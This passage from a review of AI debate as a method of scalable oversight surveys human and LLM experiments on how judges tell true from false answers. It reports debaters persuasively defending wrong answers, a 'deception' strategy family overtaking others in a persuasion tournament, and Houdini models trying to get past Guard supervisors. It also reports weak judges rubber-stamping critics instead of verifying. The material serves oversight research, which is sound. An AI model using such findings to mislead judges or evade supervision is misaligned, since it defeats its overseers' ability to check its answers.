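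The next table combines these results with those of *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), which uses the same experiments to compare easy and hard problems. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone solved it. The second column shows the change in the experts' honesty relative to competition alone, and the third compares listeners with people who had no experts. Changes are in percentage points, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

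| Condition | Experts telling the truth | Correct answers | Earnings, easy problem | Earnings, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | – | – | 29¢ | 2¢ |
| Competition alone | – | +14 (n.s.) | 25¢ | 13¢ |
| Exchange of reasons | −11 (n.s.) | +44 | 45¢ | 12¢ |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 | 44¢ | 36¢ |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 | 53¢ | 40¢ |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 (n.s.) | +23 | 50¢ | −9¢ |
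| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 | 35¢ | 43¢ |
| Certain check | +22 (n.s.) | +54 | 45¢ | 38¢ |

These figures are statistical estimates that adjust for differences between participants, which is why one exceeds the 50 cents a listener could earn.

The 2008 paper concludes that competition alone produces enough honesty to improve decisions, which is a generous reading of the results. The gain came from cases in which both experts told the truth, where listeners were 37 points more likely to be right. Listeners seem to have assumed that two experts who agree must be honest, which was a good assumption because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. When the experts disagreed, listeners had little basis for choosing between them. The 2009 paper describes the overall result more cautiously, stating that competition tends not to help.

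The exchange of reasons is the closest of these conditions to a debate, so its results are the most useful here. The expert who wanted listeners to fail still lied every time, so exchanging reasons didn't make anyone more honest. But it helped listeners a lot on easy problems, raising their average earnings to 45 cents, from 25 with competition alone. On hard problems it didn't help, and they averaged 12 cents, compared with 13. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most listeners couldn't follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the experts just accused each other of lying. The conditional view predicts this difference between easy and hard problems.

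Fines and guaranteed checks worked on hard problems too, because a listener who trusts both experts doesn't need to understand the maths. A 50% chance of a check, with no fine, did much worse, and listeners lost money on hard problems, possibly because some of them trusted statements that nobody had checked.

Less skilled listeners also benefited. With competition alone, people with below-median maths scores earned 7 cents per problem and those with above-median scores earned 19. With free exchange of reasons, they earned 27 and 34 cents, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. However, all the participants were university students, and the "less skilled" group included people who had scored better than 87% of test takers nationally.

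### How often are real juries right?

Trials have no answer key, unlike maths problems. DNA tests have shown that some convictions were wrong, but cases with usable DNA are unusual, and the error rate of juries in those cases may not apply to others. People also mean different things by a correct verdict. A jury that acquits a guilty defendant because the evidence was weak has applied the law correctly but got the facts wrong.

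Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, found a way to estimate accuracy without knowing who was guilty. He used 290 criminal trials from four American jurisdictions in which the judges had recorded how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases. If both are right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

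0.77 = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The solution above one half is *p* = 0.87, which implies that juries were right in about 87% of cases. This is probably too high, because judges and juries see the same misleading evidence and sometimes make the same mistake. The formula counts some of that agreement as accuracy. If judges are more accurate than juries, as Spencer thinks plausible, the estimate for juries falls further. The trials were also not a random sample, and two of the four places were chosen because they had many hung juries.

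With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty. On these estimates, about one conviction in ten was wrong. Together with the conviction rate, they imply that a little over 70% of the defendants were guilty. A jury that convicted everybody would have been right that often, which makes an accuracy of 87% less impressive. That figure also doesn't measure how much the rival lawyers contributed, because nobody tried the same cases without them.

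### Fines, checks and debaters

The models that favour rival parties mostly describe people who can withhold evidence but not lie. But a debater who must defend a false answer has to assert at least one false thing. If the judge can't check that assertion, the debate is more like the case of the homeowner and the builder who forge their bills. Preventing or penalising false statements can bring a debate closer to the favourable models.

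Encouragingly, even small fines worked in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments. A 50% chance of being caught and losing $1 increased honesty almost as much as a certain fine of $15. If that carried over to debate, a judge could check a random share of the claims and penalise the false ones, which would be much less work than checking every claim.

This result may not carry over to AI systems. The expert who wanted listeners to fail gained $1 for each person who switched from the right answer to the wrong one, so a $1 fine should not have deterred anyone who expected to fool two people. The students were often honest anyway, perhaps because they disliked lying or being caught. A model trained to win has no such reluctance unless something else in its training provides it, so it would probably need a penalty larger than what it could gain by lying. The $15 fine was large enough, because an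 expert who changed all 11 listeners' answers would gain only $11.

The experimenters could also fine every lie because they knew the answers. A debate judge doesn't know them, so penalties have to depend on smaller things that someone can verify, such as whether a quotation appears in the source. This check stops a debater from inventing quotations, but not from leaving out the sentence that follows one.

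## Experiments in which only the debaters can read the evidence

Many AI debate experiments rely on checking the debaters' quotations. In the standard hidden-text experiment, two debaters read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it, while the judge never sees the story. The debaters can quote from the story, and a simple program marks a quotation as verified if the same words appear in the text.

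The stories and questions usually come from *QuALITY* (2021), by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and people who had read a whole passage wrote the questions. Careful readers get 93.5% right, but people in a hurry get only about half. Debate researchers pick the hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but everyone got right with unlimited time. They keep two of the four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Most of the stories are old science fiction, so general knowledge is little help.

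One question in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) is whether an alien ship that has trapped a group of people is mainly concerned with delivering them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The false side argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The true side replied that the story never mentions any. The program can confirm that the story contains the line about the masters, but no quotation can show that the story doesn't mention bounty hunters. The judge has to infer this from the false side's failure to quote such a mention, which would have helped its case.

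### Two failures and then a success

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to make a short case for each answer, with up to three quotations. Online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the story available to them. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a follow-up survey, almost a quarter of the workers said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

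The writers hadn't seen each other's work, so perhaps judges needed to see each side reply to the other. The two-turn experiment added counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges five minutes with the story for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. Rewarding judges for abstaining when unsure didn't reveal a benefit either.

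These judges could read part of the story, and even those who saw no arguments saw the quotations. The experiments therefore suggest that arguments add little for someone who already has the best quotations and a few minutes to look through the story. They don't provide much evidence about judges who have to rely entirely on the debaters.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University took the story away from the judge. They also recruited better debaters, mostly members of the university's debate team. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

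log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

A judge who ends at 50% scores −1 before the penalty for extra rounds. One who ends at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so judges do best to report their uncertainty honestly. The penalty discouraged judges from reading most of the story by asking for more and more quotations. On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of it.

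Judges were right in 84% of debates between human experts and 74% of consultancies with human experts, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no detectable benefit.

GPT-4's failure seems to have come more from its own lack of skill than from debate itself. People who had to defend a wrong answer as consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges that they chose correctly more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). It also debated poorly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% when people debated. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy and GPT-4 several months after the human debates began,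 and the participants changed over that time.

A research update from Anthropic (2023) described a simpler format, in which two copies of Claude 2 each made one speech without seeing the other's. The judge, also based on Claude 2, was right 73.1% of the time, and 77.7% after training on debates with known answers. But a judge that saw only the question and the two options was right about 67% of the time, perhaps because the questions were less strictly filtered or the stories were in the model's training data.

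*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found a large gain with AI debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo each made three speeches of up to 150 words, writing at the same time in each round. Consultants had 300 words per speech, so that judges read about the same amount in both conditions. The judge was either GPT-4-Turbo or one of 21 people.

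| Experts and judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo judged by GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate raised accuracy 28 points above the no-argument baseline for both model and human judges, although the human baseline came from a separate batch of questions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by 22 points for the model and 10 for people, which matches the gain Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. Much of the model's larger gain reflects how badly it judged consultants, since it scored 54%, close to the 50% it would have scored by believing all of them.

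It isn't obvious why Khan and colleagues succeeded where the earlier GPT-4 debates had failed. Their final debaters used a newer model and chose each speech from 16 drafts. But the debaters in their first trial with people used a version of GPT-4 like the one in the earlier study and didn't choose among drafts, and human accuracy in debates was at least 86% in all their trials with GPT-4 models. Better instructions, fixed three-round debates or different judges may have mattered more than the newer model.

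### Rating twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues also tested directly whether better arguing helps the true side. They created 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models and measured how persuasive each was.

The researchers mainly strengthened debaters with best-of-N, which generates up to 32 versions of each speech and picks the one with the highest score. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, read each version next to a stock reply in which the opponent merely claimed to be right, and estimated the probability that it would side with the speech. In one story, the narrator suspects a man of posing as an alien, and the debate was about whether he sees the man as a hero. One version of a speech scored 99.98% and another 95.4%, so the debater used the first. This selection rewards only persuasiveness and doesn't use the correct answer. The researchers also tried having another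 model criticise a draft so that the debater could revise it, but this helped less.

The debaters then met in a tournament of four rounds, which paired debaters with similar records. Each match covered 291 questions, and each debater argued both sides of every question. The researchers turned the results into *Elo ratings*, the system used in chess:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of strength. The fitted ratings minimize the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates, and the rating of Claude 2.1 with no selection of speeches was set to zero. Averaged over three AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60. By the formula, the GPT-4-Turbo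 debater should beat the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater 76% of the time.

These ratings measure only persuasiveness. To relate persuasiveness to truth, Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for arguing for correct and incorrect answers, as Kenton and colleagues later did. Debaters' ratings were generally higher when they argued for correct answers, and the difference grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall.

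Finally, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. When the debaters are identical, a judge accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of about 200 Elo points between the two sides, or a truth advantage *t* of about 1.15.

In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as best-of-N made consultants more persuasive. Those with wrong answers gained more than those with right answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve arguments for wrong answers. In a debate, selection also improves the debater arguing against the wrong answer.

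These results are the best early evidence for the optimistic view, because nobody rewarded the debaters for being right. Several things limit how far they go:

- The models' training had encouraged honesty, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this with careful instructions and tempting wrong answers, but some of the truth advantage may still reflect reluctance to lie. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.
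- Picking the best of 16 or 32 speeches is mild pressure compared with training. GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16.
- When a different model selected the speeches, accuracy was lower and its link with skill was weaker. On the other hand, two judges that had played no part in the selection, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, also became more accurate as the debaters' ratings rose.
- With human judges, two low-rated debaters produced lower accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo, as expected. But the results for the two were very similar, although 139 points separated them. Human judges seem to respond to different things from AI judges.

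Anthropic found no strong relationship between its debaters' ratings and judges' accuracy, although judges were much less accurate when one debater was far better than the other. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters raised accuracy, but by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) kept the model fixed and changed its instructions. The experiment began with 35 debating strategies in seven families, such as rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, the lower-rated half of each family was dropped, and a language model wrote variations on the survivors. In one run with a small model and ten questions, a strategy's rating had a correlation of 0.89 with judge accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because ten questions are very few and one family consisted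 of deliberately inept strategies, which make almost any measure of skill look good. In a run with 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of it, but deception overtook it in the last two generations, so a rising rating doesn't show which kind of skill is improving.

### What actually helps the judge?

The judge in these debates sees excerpts from the story, an assurance that the excerpts are genuine, an argument for each side, and the debaters' replies. Any of these could explain the gain in accuracy.

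Khan and colleagues tested a GPT-4-Turbo judge with the debaters' arguments alone, quotations alone, and both together. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater with a false answer could make things up. It was higher with both, and much higher with quotations alone. The same order held in consultancy. This fits the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which quotations helped but arguments didn't. The debaters' prose apparently helped the false side more than the true one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find a bare list of quotations hard to use.

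In these experiments, the stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while the weaker ones invented quotations more often. The judge was therefore persuaded partly by good evidence, and the story usually contains more of it for a true answer. A debater that became more persuasive by writing more smoothly might not have raised accuracy.

Verification helps only if the judge takes it into account. At first, the AI judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. Khan and colleagues showed this by changing the labels in finished debates. With the original instructions, accuracy was the same whichever side's quotations they relabelled as unverified. After they gave the judge stricter instructions, accuracy was high when they relabelled the false side's quotations and low when they relabelled the true side's. The judge was now relying on the labels, so a faulty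 label could mislead it.

Having an opponent also helps judges, and not only by adding quotations. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, both per round and in total, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. A consultant defending a wrong answer chose quotations that seemed to support it and left out the rest. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of such a consultant. Like Shin's arbitrator, judges couldn't tell whether a silent consultant was hiding anything. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and wants to quote the missing passage.

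Replies seem to contribute less, at least for AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate after one or two rounds, and adding more, up to six, didn't help. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Arnesen and colleagues found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. Letting human judges question the AI debaters made no difference either.

People may still benefit from replies. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a poor response to the opponent contributed to 26% of human judges' errors. But the most common problem, present in 67% of those errors, was that the true side had chosen poor quotations. Often it never quoted a line in the story that would have settled the matter.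 More skilful debaters could choose better quotations, which may be why accuracy rose with skill.

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from two opposed readers choosing genuine passages for the judge, but a judge who has time to read the story still does better by reading it. A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the text was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 62% of the gap between guessing and reading, compared with 13% for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate did not beat giving the judge the article. Human judges scored 88%, close to the 89% that people who could read the text had scored on hard QuALITY questions. But Khan and colleagues had removed the more ambiguous questions, so readers would probably have scored above 89% on the rest.

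### When the judge can check only a few claims

The quotation program checks every marked quotation from both sides. In a small experiment from 2026, letting the judge check just a few claims made verdicts worse than no checking at all.

The debaters were two copies of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They had read page-long descriptions of invented continents, and they argued about 106 questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened one country's economy relative to another's. There were two judges, one the same size as the debaters and the other with 8 billion parameters. Neither had read the descriptions, but each could send a limited number of claims to a fact-checker, another copy of the debaters' model, which had read them. The checker answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

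| Claims the judge could check | Accuracy, large judge | Accuracy, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 100% | not tested |

Two kinds of mistake explain the cases in which a judge was right without checks and wrong with them. The small judge usually confirmed something true but irrelevant that the false side had said, and then trusted that side's conclusion. In the necklace case, this would be like confirming that the colonel had large pockets and convicting him because of that. The large judge's mistakes more often came from wrong answers by the checker. The judge once asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no" instead, and the judge lost confidence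 in a side that had told the truth.

A better checker could prevent the second kind of mistake, so this isn't strong evidence against checking in general. The large judge also had almost no room to improve on 98.1%. That figure is suspiciously high for a judge that knew nothing about these continents. The wording of the answers may have given some of them away, and the experiment had no direct-answering condition to test this. The 100% for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other figures.

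Still, the small judge may have made a similar mistake to Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners, who lost money on hard problems when the experimenters checked only some statements. In both cases, a partial check may have led them to trust a speaker too much. Verified quotations carry the same risk, because the "verified" label shows only that the words are in the story. For example, the case for the bounty hunters included a genuine line about the alien ship's masters.

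### Missing information and missing ability

In a hidden-text experiment, the judge could easily understand the information it lacks. Once the side arguing for the true answer shows the judge the right sentence, the judge can usually see why it matters. The experiments therefore test whether two opponents will show the right sentences to a judge who hasn't read the source.

These experiments closely resemble the case of the builder and the homeowner, who could hide the repair bill but not forge it. The debaters can lie in their own words but not in verified quotations, and each can quote evidence the other leaves out. Economic theory predicts that opposition will help under these conditions, and the experiments with skilled debaters support this prediction. The result is useful in itself because AI systems can already read far more contracts, records and computer code than their users have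 time for.

A judge who lacks ability, rather than access to the evidence, may read a whole proof and still not know which debater is right about a disputed step. There may be no single sentence that settles the dispute, and quoting the proof accurately doesn't make it easier to follow. If the argument is obfuscated, the debaters can't point to the flaw either. None of the QuALITY experiments tests these situations.

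Khan and colleagues tried tasks without a hidden text before settling on QuALITY. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than the best method without debate on nine of ten standard tests. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better on a broad exam of general and academic knowledge after reading debates between copies of GPT-4 than when it answered directly. The researchers suspected that it couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. On very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

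Hiding the text also forces the judge to depend on the debaters. A judge that knows something about the subject can ignore a bad debate, and if it can't tell good debates from bad ones, it may do better by ignoring both. Among the QuALITY debates that human judges got wrong, 26% had a correct answer that was difficult to show by quoting, and 14% had one that required a large inference from the text. These questions are more like disputes in which a judge needs ability as well as information.

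The researchers recognised this limit early. Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, called for harder tests on which even careful, well-resourced judges would need the debaters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the core difficulty as simulating the capability gap between people and the superhuman systems they would supervise. Later experiments, including those of Carro and colleagues, no longer gave debaters privileged access to the answers and relied instead on differences in capability between debaters and judges.

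## Experiments in which the judge can see the whole problem

In a visible-problem experiment, the judge has the same question and facts as the debaters but is less capable. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broad set of these experiments. For comparison, they also ran tasks in which the judge could not see the text.

Three of their nine tasks hid an article from the judge. In the other six, the judge could see the whole problem. These six covered college exams, school mathematics, formal logic, popular misconceptions, graduate-level science and questions about images. The science questions also appeared among the hidden-article tasks, with an article that explained the answer. Each task had 128 two-option questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

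Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but when judges could see the whole problem, it gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. More turns, best-of-N selection and step-by-step reasoning by the judge changed little. The researchers say that a clear win over answering alone would have been strong evidence for debate.

They suggest that the judges may have done poorly because developers mostly train and test language models on answering questions, which gives the models much less practice at weighing a debate. Judges trained to weigh debates might do better, as Anthropic's did on hidden-text debates.

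The results look better for debate when the models choose what to argue. In open consultancy, the judge was as likely to believe the consultant when the consultant had picked the wrong answer as when it had picked the right one. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the consultant's answers in both cases, and the consultant is right 84% of the time. The judge's verdicts are then correct 77% of the time, but they don't help tell right answers from wrong ones, because 84% of the answers it accepts are right and so are 84% of those it rejects. A model trained on these verdicts would earn as much reward for a wrong answer as for a right one.

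In *open debate*, one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and a second has to argue against that answer. The judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater was right, and much better when it was wrong. Adding an opponent therefore made the verdicts a better training signal, even though the opponent sometimes persuaded the judge to reject a correct answer.

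A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' forum post suggested a harsher test of consultancy. The consultant would draft eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever one the judge found most convincing. This would measure whether the judge's own preferences favour the truth, without relying on the consultant to try to be right. The commenter admitted that the test is a little unrealistic, since it almost gives the consultant a perfect model of the judge.

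### How weak can the judge be?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. They set up four games between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. In the debate game, the Guard judges two Houdinis who argue about questions that invite popular misconceptions. The Guard did better as its general ability rose, but the Houdinis' ability made little difference.

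The researchers then estimated how often supervision would succeed if trusted models oversaw stronger ones, step by step, across a total gap of 400 Elo points. In an ordinary contest with that gap, the weaker player wins about 9% of the time. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a backdoor in a program, and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fall further if the supervised system is stronger still. The rules may partly explain debate's lead, because a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time, and a Guard looking for a backdoor can't reach that rate by guessing.

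If the judge's ability matters this much, debate may not help judges below a certain level of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes this idea to Irving and Askell (2019) and says that only experiments with people can show whether human judges reach that level.

### A critic who is free to agree

In open debate, the second debater must object even when the first is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops this requirement. In its proposer-critic debate, one model solves a problem, and a second copy of that model reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then write two rounds of speeches, speaking simultaneously in each round. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

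The experiments used 976 programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 logic puzzles. A solution to a programming problem counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out a rule from them and apply it to a new grid. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution in full.

An invented example shows how a critic might help. A program is supposed to find the largest number in a list. It stores 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it meets a larger one. This works on most lists, and a hurried judge might accept it. A critic can suggest trying the list −3, −7. Neither number is larger than 0, so the program returns 0, which isn't in the list. The judge can confirm this in seconds but might never have thought to try negative numbers.

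Elasky and colleagues didn't use accuracy as their main measure, because a judge who accepts everything will look good whenever most solutions are correct. They used *macro-F1* instead. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", one first calculates

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

A hit is a solution that correctly gets the label, a false alarm is one that wrongly gets it, and a miss is one that should have got it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

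Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375. A second judge accepts 40 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 40 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is also 60%, but its macro-F1 is 0.58 because it identifies some of the incorrect solutions.

The next table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The maths results come from the researchers' June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* In the "answer only" condition, the judge sees the solution with no further argument. In consultancy, the proposer also defends the solution. With "one critique", the judge sees the solution and the critic's first message but no speeches.

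| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
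| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. With simpler judge instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points because the judge did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable.

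The gains came mainly from identifying incorrect solutions more accurately. For the three successful pairs, the F1 score for "incorrect" rose by 21 to 25 points, while the score for "correct" rose by only 4 to 7. The Gemini and Qwen judges had accepted the proposer's claims too readily. Opus 4.5 had instead rejected too many correct solutions, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them. The critic could help with both errors because it was allowed to agree with the proposer.

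Elasky and colleagues count five gains over consultancy among the eight rows. The maths gains are smaller when measured against the answer-only column. On maths, all three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than when they saw only the solution, so debate was partly making up for harm done by consultancy. The gpt-oss pair gained 6 points over consultancy but did no better than with the answer alone, and the larger Qwen pair's gain shrinks from 15 points to 5. The three gains on code and logic remain, at 15 to 19 points over the answer alone.

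A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions, so two judges who guess at random can get different scores if one accepts more often. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score. For the larger Qwen pair on code, random guessing would give debate an advantage of about one point, but the measured advantage was 14. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by about 8 points for this pair and 11 for each of the two logic pairs.

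The same commenter said that this format sounded more like a grader with extra help than like adversarial debate. That seems right, because the critic got no reward for defeating the proposer and had no incentive to raise insincere objections. The experiment shows that a second opinion from a stronger model can help a weaker judge, but it doesn't test whether a contest between two models that are both rewarded for winning would help as much.

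### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own and classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. Checking was easier than solving even in the unsuccessful pairs, so that gap isn't enough to make a pair successful. The critic's lead over the judge distinguished the successful pairs. The researchers measured this lead as how much more accurate the critic was, when deciding whether to agree or disagree, than a judge who saw only the answer. Among the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair on code and less than a point better in the smaller Qwen pair.

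For the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairs, the judge did so in 91% to 100% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time in consultancy, but only 31% in debate and 16% when it saw a single critique. For the small Qwen judge, the corresponding figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. Once somebody else had commented on the solution, these judges tended only to report the comments. When the weaker judges did check, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

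Neither unsuccessful pair had a much better critic or a judge that checked carefully, and no pair had only one of the two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The unsuccessful pairs might have failed only because the critic wasn't much better, since a judge gains little by carefully checking a critic with no more knowledge than it has. The experiment also covered only five pairs, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. The successful pairs were the most capable models in the set, and only strong pairs attempted the logic puzzles.

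A simple threshold for the judge's ability doesn't explain when debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. A judge may be very bad at finding a rule but quite good at confirming that a proposed rule fails on one of the examples.

It is less certain whether the successful judges did this. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if they simply copied the critic. The update reports that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's *recall*, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably often "just rubber stamping", although they had told it to verify the solution for itself.

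The drop somewhat exaggerates the copying, because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which the judge would have struggled with anyway. The models in each pair also came from the same developer and may share blind spots. But the high checking rates provide little reassurance, because the researchers measured them only for correct verdicts. They therefore don't show whether checking ever kept a judge from following a mistaken critic.

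A judge who copies the critic does well if the critic is honest and more accurate than the judge, but then a developer could use the critic's verdict directly, without a judge. Supervisors need a judge because the critic might be wrong or dishonest, and a judge who copies is useless in those cases.

One way to test for copying is to ask the judge what is wrong with a solution. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most debate experiments score only the verdict. In the largest-number example, a critic might wrongly claim that the program fails on the list 2, 5. A judge who believed this would reject the program and get full marks without identifying the actual fault.

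The researchers assembled long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked the errors. Some of the programming arguments reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify the error. Experimenters can use these to check whether a critic found the real flaw and whether the judge understood it.

It could also explain why debate gets worse on harder questions, if it does. Judges might become less reliable, with their errors favouring neither side, or the truth advantage might shrink, so that debaters do better by making misleading arguments. The second possibility would be much worse for training, and judge accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two.

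### Is one critique enough?

In the table above, one critique and full debate have almost the same results for the three successful pairs on code and logic. The judge gave the same verdict in both conditions 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend using one critique, which takes less computation. One model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides. Replacing the critic with a second independent consultant didn't have the same effect on code, so the improvement doesn't come just from more text or computing power.

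This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding about extra turns, and rebuttal also added little in the hidden-text experiment by Arnesen and colleagues.

Rebuttals may have added so little in these experiments because a competing program or a coloured grid is short enough for the judge to read, and a critic can state its flaw in a sentence or two. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, Bob needed several rounds to lead the judge to the number 51. A single message saying "your total is too high" would have been true but useless. Extra rounds should matter most when the solution is too long to check and its flaw takes several steps to find, but none of these experiments tested such a case.

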